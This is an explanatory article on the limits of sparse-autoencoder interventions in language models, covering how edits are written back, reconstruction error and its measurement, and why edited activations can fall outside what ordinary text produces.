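# The limits of autoencoder-based interventions on language models

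## What is an autoencoder-based intervention?

An autoencoder-based intervention is an experiment on a language model. A researcher translates one of the model's internal states into a list of interpretable parts, changes an entry in the list, translates the list back into an internal state, and lets the model continue from there. The model's subsequent output is evidence about the part that changed. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers use these interventions to control models and to test explanations of them.

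The best-known example comes from Anthropic's research on its own model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a component of the model's internal state that is active on text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### Activations and superposition

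A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which process the sequence through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a vector of numbers called the *activation*. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

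Information moves only forwards along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. An edit to the residual stream also spreads forwards, affecting every later layer at its own position and, through attention, which carries information between positions, the later positions too.

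The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that they store more of these directions than the space has dimensions. The second claim is called the superposition hypothesis. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, and the slight overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. Templeton and colleagues treat both claims as hypotheses, and the case for the sparse autoencoder depends on them.

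### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations they have collected from the language model. It has an encoder, which reads an activation and gives each entry in a large learned set a strength, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths. The entries are the *features*. Write $x$ for an activation with $D$ numbers and $F$ for the number of features. The encoder of Templeton and colleagues computes the strength of feature $i$ as

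$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + a_i),$$

where $w_i$ is a learned vector of weights, $a_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then forms

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $b$ is a learned vector that does not depend on the input, and $d_i$ is the *decoder direction* of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction for each unit of its strength. Training looks for the weights that minimise

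$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big],$$

an average over the collected activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder direction, the network could dodge the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

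Other SAEs differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. Jørgensen and Hansen's SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, and another design keeps the few largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. In all of these, the decoder still outputs a weighted sum of directions, which is the only property required for the arithmetic of editing. Transcoders and natural language autoencoders are related to SAEs and also support interventions. Transcoders use sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, while natural language autoencoders describe the activation in a passage of text.

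The loss does not measure how the language model uses an activation. The SAE learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a few features, which may or may not be the quantities the model computes with.

The rebuilding is imperfect as well. The *reconstruction error* is the difference $e = x - \hat{x}$, so that by definition

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e .$$

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error $e$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an error of 1–15% of the variance on Pythia-70M, a much smaller open model. A researcher who edits features has to decide what to do with this error.

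### Writing an edit back into the model

Suppose a researcher changes the strength of feature $j$ from $f_j$ to a new value $f_j'$ and leaves every other strength alone. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, the edited reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + (f_j' - f_j)\, d_j .$$

The simplest way to put this back is *full replacement*, which discards the original activation and uses $\hat{x}'$ instead. Every later layer then works from the autoencoder's version of the activation, without the reconstruction error.

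An *error-preserving edit* adds the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen, who credit the procedure to Templeton and colleagues, compute $e$ first, then set the chosen feature to its new value, decode, add $e$ to the result and pass the sum to the rest of the model, at every token. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, do likewise in order to generate passages for social-science experiments that differ in one chosen respect. They keep the error to preserve the original model's performance and nuances. Substituting the definition of $e$ shows what the procedure amounts to:

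$$\hat{x}' + e = \hat{x} + (f_j' - f_j)\, d_j + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (f_j' - f_j)\, d_j .$$

Because the reconstruction cancels, an error-preserving edit simply adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the model's own activation. The autoencoder provides that direction and a measurement of the feature's current strength, and the other features have no effect on the edit. Full replacement and the error-preserving edit differ by exactly $e$, for any feature and any size of change. If the researcher changes nothing, so that $f_j' = f_j$, the error-preserving edit returns $x$ and full replacement returns $\hat{x}$.

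*Direct addition* leaves out the reading as well. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, a test of whether AI agents can find the right feature for a given concept, steer with the rule

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the experimenter sets.

A case with two dimensions and two features makes the differences visible. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, let the constant $b$ be zero, and let the encoder give strengths 1 and 2 to an activation whose true value is $x = (2.3, 1.8)$. The reconstruction is

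$$\hat{x} = 1\cdot(1, 0) + 2\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6),$$

and the error is $e = (0.1, 0.2)$. Now set feature 2 to zero. Full replacement gives the model $(1, 0)$. The error-preserving edit gives it $(1.1, 0.2)$, which is also what one gets by subtracting $2d_2 = (1.2, 1.6)$ from the true activation. Direct addition with $\alpha = -2$ produces $(1.1, 0.2)$ too.

That last agreement holds only for this token. On a token where feature 2 has strength 0.5, an error-preserving edit that sets it to zero subtracts $0.5\,d_2$, and on a token where the feature is inactive, the edit subtracts nothing. Direct addition with $\alpha = -2$ subtracts $2d_2$ on every token. On these two tokens, that leaves the activation with the equivalent of a negative feature strength, which the encoder never assigns.

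### Steering, clamping, ablation and patching

Researchers also name interventions by the value they choose for the new strength.

*Clamping* holds a feature at a constant strength, whatever the text. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, that constant was ten times the feature's maximum strength. In the two-feature example, suppose feature 2 has a maximum strength of 2. Clamping it to 20 with an error-preserving edit adds $18\,d_2$ and changes $(2.3, 1.8)$ to $(13.1, 16.2)$, a vector about seven times as long.

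*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation to change behaviour. Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping a feature, in which case the multiple varies from token to token with the strength the feature already had. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the procedure more loosely, as adding a constant in the direction of the feature. Feldman and colleagues increase the feature's strength in proportion to the length of the activation at each token, so that the increase stays the same size relative to the activation throughout the text.

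Researchers usually choose the strength of the intervention by trial and error. Jørgensen and Hansen try strengths from 100 to 575 and keep, for each feature, the one rated best for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. Tan and colleagues calibrate $\alpha$ on five separate prompts so that the output does not degenerate. Both procedures select for good text without checking whether the edited activation resembles one that the model would produce unaided.

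*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution by setting its strength to zero or to a reference value, such as its average over a dataset. The two can differ a lot for a feature that is nearly always active, because zero is then an unusual value.

*Patching* takes the new value from another prompt. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is" as the next word. They run the model on the singular prompt, set one component to the value it has on the plural prompt, and record how far the measure moves:

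$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt being run, $m$ is the measure, $a$ is the component, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on the other prompt, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. IE stands for indirect effect. The component can be a neuron, the strength of a feature, or the reconstruction error itself, which Marks and colleagues patch and ablate like any other component. An advantage of patching is that the imposed value occurred on real text, though alongside different activations.

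### When is an activation off-distribution?

Anthropic warned in 2024 that its additive edits might produce internal states that are extreme, or "ungrammatical" for the model. This warning is imprecise because such states could be "off-distribution" in at least two senses.

In the strict sense, an activation is off-distribution if no input produces it. A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so prompts can produce only isolated points in the continuous space of activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector produces one of these points with probability zero. The proof covers random vectors and vectors computed by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. A decoder direction comes from a separately trained network, so the theorem does not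 directly cover it, but there is little reason to expect a different result.

The strict reading is problematic because almost every edit fails it equally. The theorem rules out an exact match between an edited activation and one that ordinary text produces, but it sets no minimum distance between them. An edited activation could therefore be extremely close to an ordinary one and still fail the test.

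One can instead ask how rare an activation is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an edited activation divergent when it departs from the model's natural distribution, the spread of activations that arise without intervention. One of its measures of this departure is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The paper compares the distance between edited and natural activations with the distance between two sets of natural activations.

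How rare an activation is depends on the inputs it is compared with. The strength that a Golden Gate Bridge feature has in a travel guide is uncommon but real among activations from web text at large, and may never occur among activations from prompts about tax law. Comparing clouds of activations can miss this entirely, because shuffling the natural activations among their prompts leaves the cloud unchanged, even though nearly every prompt now has the wrong activation. Such a comparison can also miss mismatches between neighbouring positions. Mishra and colleagues prove that if a specially chosen vector forces the activation at one token to match that of another prompt, the two prompts' activations almost surely differ again at the next token, because the earlier text still differs.

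The following sections therefore use "off-distribution" for an activation that ordinary inputs never or almost never produce at the same place in the model. They specify the comparison inputs when the choice of inputs affects the result.

### Circuits, and two questions about a successful edit

A *circuit* is a specified set of components and connections proposed to carry out the computation behind a behaviour, which is a much larger claim than that a single feature has some effect. Marks and colleagues treat feature strengths and reconstruction errors at particular tokens as the nodes of a graph, and keep the nodes with a large estimated effect on the output and the strongest links between them. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", the next verb must agree with "athlete". Their circuit for this task in Pythia-70M contains features that detect the number of the subject,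 features that detect the boundary of the intervening clause, and features that favour a singular or plural verb.

Researchers often use interventions to go from noticing a feature to making claims about it, and an experiment by Templeton and colleagues illustrates the difficulties. They found a feature that is active on code for functions that add. They then showed Claude 3 Sonnet a function that multiplies its two arguments and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Without intervention, the model answered 2. When they clamped the addition feature to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

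The edited state may not be evidence about ordinary ones, because five times the maximum is far outside the feature's usual range and the code contained no addition. The model may have processed the edit as a strong case of something familiar. Or it may have produced 3 through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that natural activations in that context leave inactive and that the edit switches on. Grant and colleagues construct synthetic examples in which such a pathway produces exactly the behaviour the experimenter's hypothesis predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that treating an intervention as evidence about a natural mechanism assumes that the edited state is one the model could plausibly be in.

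The other question would remain even if every edited activation were ordinary. Suppose the researchers had given the feature exactly the strength it has on real addition code, and the answer had again changed to 3. They would know that the feature can change the answer, but not how much of the model's everyday addition depends on it, which other features do the same work, or what the later layers do with the signal. Templeton and colleagues also looked at ordinary runs. When the model executes code that adds, they found the feature among the ten with the strongest attributions, which are estimates of each feature's contribution to the output. That is good evidence that the feature takes part in the computation, but the rest of the circuit is still unknown.

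## How much does the reconstruction change the model before anything is edited?

Full replacement changes two things at once: it applies the edit and drops the reconstruction error. If $m$ is any measure of the output, the total change splits into two parts:

$$m(\hat{x}') - m(x) = \big[m(\hat{x}') - m(\hat{x})\big] + \big[m(\hat{x}) - m(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the edit. The second is the effect of the reconstruction error alone, which is present even when nothing is edited. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call this second effect the *splice cost* when it is measured by the model's prediction loss. They judge a feature's importance by the first bracket only, comparing the reconstruction without the feature to the intact reconstruction.

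An error-preserving edit avoids the change caused by splicing in the reconstruction, but the activation still contains the error, which the features do not describe. If the SAE captures only part of a concept, the rest is in the error, and later layers can still use it after the feature is set to zero.

### Measuring the change

To measure how much the reconstruction changes the model, researchers replace the activation at one layer with its unedited reconstruction, usually at every token, and run the model on ordinary text. They then compare its next-token predictions with those of the original model.

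One measure is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An increase of one nat means the geometric mean of $p$ has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

The other measure is the *KL divergence*, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens. If the original model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$, and the model with the reconstruction gives it $Q(t)$, then

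$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the correct one, the cross-entropy is the same as before. The KL divergence is $0.3 \log 4 \approx 0.42$ nats, because the model now prefers a different runner-up.

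KL divergence is a stricter test than loss. It is arguably too strict, since some differences among unlikely tokens may be noise that an explanation doesn't need to cover. But a model's confident mistakes are part of its behaviour, and a reconstruction can change them without raising the loss.

### Loss recovered and variance explained

Papers often convert the loss into a score called *loss recovered*:

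$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction does as well as the original activation, and 0 means it does no better than zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes SAEs with far fewer learned decoder weights, still uses this formula.

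Loss recovered makes reconstructions look better than they are because its denominator is so large. Setting the whole residual stream to zero at some layer destroys nearly everything the model has computed about the text. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. Loss recovered is then $(13-3)/(13-2) = 10/11$, or about 91%, even though the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by well over half, from $e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$ to $e^{-3} \approx 5\%$.

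Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a page titled *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on an SAE with 16,384 features for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The loss is 2.94 without the SAE, 3.05 with it and 12.44 with the activation ablated, for a score of 0.99. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.44. On this scale, a much worse SAE that raised the loss by half a nat would still score 0.95.

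The plain increase in loss is more informative. For the Gemma SAE it is 0.11 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a tenth. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report similar increases for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active features, a standard SAE at layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10 nats, and an SAE whose layer is chosen for each token raised it by 0.11.

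A tenth of a nat is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much one inserted reconstruction increases the loss of a small model. That increase may still be serious, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows and even a small increase can cancel the benefit of a large part of the training. An analysis that follows features through several layers also has to insert several reconstructions, each computed from a residual stream that already contains the earlier errors.

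The share of variance explained can mislead as well. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten models. These models contain *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. As a result, a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. Let $w$ be that direction's share. If the SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, all the unexplained variance lies in the remaining share $1-w$, and

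$$\text{unexplained outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained in total}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The problem is much milder in several published collections of SAEs, where error outside that direction is 1.02–1.05 times the total. Preprocessing, such as normalising activations before training, accounts for part of the difference.

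The same work found that a reconstruction can be accurate even when its individual features are partly artefacts. The SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from several features that each point partly elsewhere, as long as their unwanted components cancel. Ablating one of these features breaks the cancellation. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A large first bracket in the equation above can therefore come from disrupting how the autoencoder builds its reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred in every affected model, and the damage to the model fell by up to 44%.

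### Is the error worse than random noise?

In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee asked whether reconstructions damage a model more than their distance from the original activation would suggest. He ran SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, on 2 million tokens. He compared replacing each activation with its reconstruction to replacing it with the original activation plus a random vector as long as the reconstruction error. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence from the original predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer.

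Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but this shrinkage did not account for it. The reconstruction remained more than twice as harmful when he replaced the activation at a single token, so the gap did not depend on errors compounding across tokens. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few extreme cases were not driving the average.

For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. An attention output is one layer's contribution to the residual stream, so replacing the whole stream is a much larger intervention. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Inserting a residual-stream SAE raised the loss more than inserting one on attention or feed-forward outputs, even though all three left a similar share of variance unexplained.

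Researchers disagreed about what the gap meant. One possible explanation is that the SAE omits some features entirely, so its error contains directions that the model uses and that random noise mostly lacks.

A more favourable interpretation is that the SAE has found the right directions but gets their strengths wrong. In 768 dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 4%, of its length. If later layers read the activation along particular directions and suppress small values as interference, random noise will barely affect them, whereas the SAE's errors along those directions would change the very values they use. On this interpretation, reconstructions should almost always do worse than noise of equal length. Gurnee's results for individual tokens were more mixed, with many reconstructions far worse than the noise and many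 others close to its average.

The comparison with random noise might also be unfair. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, while random noise is spread evenly across all directions, so most of it lies where the model may not be sensitive.

Lee and Heimersheim tested this last possibility in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). For one baseline, they drew two random vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the result to the length of the reconstruction error. For a second, they used the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. An earlier study had moved the original activation towards another one, but they avoided this because it partly subtracts the original activation and is especially disruptive.

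They reproduced Gurnee's gap against evenly spread noise. The gap was generally smaller against the new baselines, and at layer 6 it nearly vanished for SAEs with a range of sparsity levels, though results at other layers varied considerably. Engels, Smith and Tegmark later described the effect as disappearing under such baselines in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which overstates the layer-by-layer results.

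The reply rebuts the claim that SAE errors are abnormally harmful, at least at layer 6, but the errors still do damage. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features. An SAE error that does as much damage as this mixture may well consist of features too, so the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation that the errors do damage because they contain features the SAE missed.

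### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues examined the error directly, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation as well as possible, and wrote

$$e = Bx + n,$$

where $Bx$ is the linear part and $n$ is the rest. If SAE errors were random noise, $B$ would predict almost nothing. In fact the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. The size of the error was even more predictable. A linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

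This result would occur if the SAE ignored some subspace of the activations, because the error would then contain the activation's component in that subspace, which is a linear function of $x$. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part of the error holds features the SAE has yet to learn. In the middle layers they studied, the linear part shrank as the number of features grew, while the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as long as the number of active features was fixed. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries will reduce the error without eliminating it.

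It is less clear what the nonlinear part consists of. Its length is harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it is not just a sum of missed features. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, in a case where both were about equally large. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest and do not identify what the nonlinear part is. It may contain nonlinear transformations of features, which a weighted sum of directions may be unable to capture. A more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

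When the researchers added either part of the error $e$ back to the reconstruction, the model recovered predictive performance roughly in proportion to the part's size. The nonlinear remainder therefore matters about as much for its size as the other part, and an experiment that discards $e$ removes information the model was using.

### Training on the model's output

An SAE trained to minimise distance treats all errors of the same length as equally bad, even though the model does not. An alternative is to train it on the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues introduced such *end-to-end* SAEs in 2024. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the procedure: insert the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at a layer, run the remaining layers on it to obtain a prediction $\hat{y}$, and adjust the SAE to minimise

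$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $y$ is the original model's prediction. Reconstruction error no longer appears in the loss.

Training this way takes much more computation, because every step passes through the language model. Karvonen's *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reduces the computation by training SAEs in the usual way and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical run. This cut the increase in cross-entropy by 20–50%, about as much as full end-to-end training. At that rate, an increase of 0.11 nats would fall to between 0.06 and 0.09. Several other short fine-tuning methods gave similar gains, but the gains did not add up when the methods were combined, which suggests they correct the same error. McDougall and colleagues apply a similar combined objective to a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

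It is much less clear that the features improve. Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs did better on some benchmark tests of feature quality and worse on others. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to minimise either distance or KL divergence. Allowing up to 50 active features helped the distance-trained SAEs much more than the KL-trained ones, whose interpretability levelled off at around 72 million training tokens. Huang, Choi and colleagues suspect that KL divergence may be too easy to minimise and so give the SAE too little to learn from. Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end features did not have stronger effects on GPT-2's output than ordinary ones, although they had expected stronger effects because the training selects for them.

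A low KL divergence can also be misleading on its own. An end-to-end SAE only has to preserve the model's final prediction, and it can do so with a reconstruction that later layers process differently from the original activation. For this reason, Braun and colleagues proposed a variant that also penalises errors in later layers. Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of end-to-end SAEs have little effect on GPT-2 until they reach a length of about 50, after which the effect rises steeply. For comparison, two real activations at the layer they studied are about 82 apart on average. An end-to-end reconstruction can therefore be far from the activation it replaces and still preserve the model's predictions.

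### Can a reconstruction improve the model?

Zeng and colleagues make the surprising claim that a reconstruction can lower the loss below that of the original model. Their method, ScopeSAE, selects a different layer for each token. At each candidate layer $l$ it computes

$$s_l = \nabla_{x_l} \log p \cdot x_l ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next token and $x_l$ is the activation. This score estimates how much $\log p$ would fall if the activation were zero. The method reconstructs only the activation with the highest score. With 64 active features, this lowered the loss of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 0.20 nats, for a loss-recovered score of 1.03.

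The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, but access to that token does not explain the fall in loss. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with the model's own top prediction instead, the loss fell by almost exactly the same amount.

Their explanation is that the reconstruction sharpens the prediction. It amplifies the component of the activation along the gradient of $\log p$ by a median factor of 1.28 and shrinks the perpendicular component to 0.87 of its length. Restoring the discarded perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33 nats. The choice of model may also matter, because the researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, on web text, where its predictions may have been easy to improve. The claim rests on a single preprint, and other groups would need to reproduce it before anyone relies on it heavily.

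Even if the result holds, a lower loss does not mean the reconstruction is more faithful to the original model. On the paper's scale, ScopeSAE's KL divergence from the original model was 495, against 109 for a standard SAE that raised the loss. When the researchers fine-tuned the decoder to match the original predictions, the divergence fell to 98, but the loss rose to slightly above the original model's. They argue that the high divergence reflects sharper predictions, not corruption. But sharper predictions still differ from the original model's, which matters to anyone trying to explain that model. A faithful reconstruction has to reproduce the original model's wrong answers. If it corrects one, a feature that seems to explain the corrected answer may not play that role when the original model runs normally.

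## Why does editing a feature produce activations that ordinary inputs do not?

Even an error-preserving edit, which only adds a multiple of one decoder direction, can produce an activation far from any that ordinary text produces. The added vector may be too long, or it may conflict with what the activation already contains. Natural activations may also lie on a curve, so a step in a straight line moves the activation off it.

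### Edits much larger than natural changes

Every feature has a range of strengths on ordinary text, and researchers often set features well beyond that range. For example, they have clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. Grant and colleagues also point to circuit-tracing experiments in which Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by up to 15. Multiplying by 15 is less extreme if the feature starts out weak, because a feature at a tenth of its maximum ends up at one and a half times the maximum.

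A large edit changes the direction of the activation as well as its length. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the edit adds 30 units at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} \approx 31.6$, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is $10/31.6 \approx 0.32$. Shrinking the result back to length 10, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does in its steering method, would leave the information the activation held about the text at about a third of its former strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that larger edits move activations further from the natural ones on average, which seems a safe assumption for edits of this size.

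Researchers use large edits because small ones often do very little. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the size of steering edits with the change that a task naturally makes to a model's activations. They steered with function vectors, which are directions for a whole task, such as translation, computed from the outputs of selected attention heads. To measure the natural change, they gave the model a prompt with ten correct examples of the task and the same prompt with the answers shuffled among the examples, then took the difference between the two activations at the final token. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. The vectors had little effect when scaled down to natural size.

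Function vectors are not SAE features, and Shih and colleagues deliberately chose settings where steering worked well, so the ratios for features could be quite different. The same work also shows that an edit of natural size can succeed, at least when training has given the model a compact representation to edit. The researchers trained models to write down a puzzle's state after each move. They then shifted a small part of the activation at one token by the difference between that part's averages in two states. In two versions of the puzzle, the models computed the next state from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions.

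### Natural values in combinations that never occur

An edit can be off-distribution even if every value in the edited activation occurs on real text. Grant and colleagues prove this for *coordinate patching*, which replaces some of the numbers in one activation with the numbers from another. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

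$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r .$$

The value $r$ is natural for either coordinate, but no natural activation has it in both.

The proof shows that some patches leave the disc, but not that most do. If the two activations are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, the patched point falls outside it with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$, or about 9.5%. If natural activations lie only on the rim, almost every patch produces a point off the rim.

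Grant and colleagues also identify which sets of activations contain the result of every possible patch. A set has this property exactly when it is a Cartesian product, meaning that it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take individually. Each value in such a combination occurs in some natural activation, so we can start with one of these activations and patch in the remaining values one at a time. If no patch leaves the set, the final combination is in the set too. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property, so a ball or a tilted box does not. Some non-convex sets also have it, such as a rectangular grid of isolated points.

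The theorem assumes that the coordinates together specify the activation uniquely and that one can change while the others stay fixed. Feature strengths in an SAE do not meet these conditions, because there are more features than dimensions and many lists of strengths decode to the same vector. The result therefore applies to features only by analogy.

The analogy is still useful because many features do not vary independently. In the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", a researcher might copy the strength of a plural-subject feature from the second prompt into the first. That strength occurred on real text, but the edited activation now has both singular-subject and plural-subject features active.

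### Features that overlap

The two directions used earlier, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, have a cosine of 0.6. Adding 5 units of $d_2$, which is the vector $(3, 4)$, raises the reading along $d_1$ by 3 even though the researcher edited only feature 2.

An encoder can correct for this if there are few enough features. Here the weights $(1, -0.75)$ respond to feature 1 but not to feature 2, because $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. With more features than dimensions, no choice of weights cancels every overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found signs of partial correction in a trained SAE. Features that more closely resembled others tended to have encoder weights that differed more from their decoder directions.

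The encoder subtracts a learned constant from each reading to suppress weak ones, but this only works while feature strengths stay within their usual range. Suppose the encoder reads feature 1 along $d_1$ and subtracts 0.6. Suppose also that $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6$ and that feature 2 never exceeds a strength of 1 on ordinary text. Feature 2 alone then adds at most 0.6 to the reading, so feature 1 stays off. If a researcher adds 5 units of $d_2$, the reading for feature 1 becomes $3 - 0.6 = 2.4$. The encoder then returns two active features for the edited activation, although the researcher intended one.

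Overlap does not make an activation unnatural on its own. Real text that activates feature 2 also moves the activation along $d_1$, and the model presumably learned to cope with that. The trouble comes when the edit pushes the overlap beyond the range in which those corrections work. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) accordingly includes overlap among its candidate predictors of side effects. Its "decoder crowding" score for a feature $f$ is

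$$G_f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{N}_K(f)} |\cos(d_f, d_g)| ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_K(f)$ contains the $K$ features whose directions are most closely aligned with $d_f$, or with its opposite. If the score is high, one cannot move far along $d_f$ without also moving along its neighbours.

### Curved sets of activations

Adding a decoder direction moves the activation in a straight line, but natural activations may lie on a curve. The standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent the days in a circle when they answer questions such as "Which day is two days after Monday?"

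If a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, every natural activation is at distance 1 from the centre, but the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from it. Adding the vector from Monday to Thursday turns Monday into Thursday, but adding it to Tuesday gives a point 1.76 from the centre instead of Friday. Moving every day forward by three requires a rotation, which adding a single direction cannot produce.

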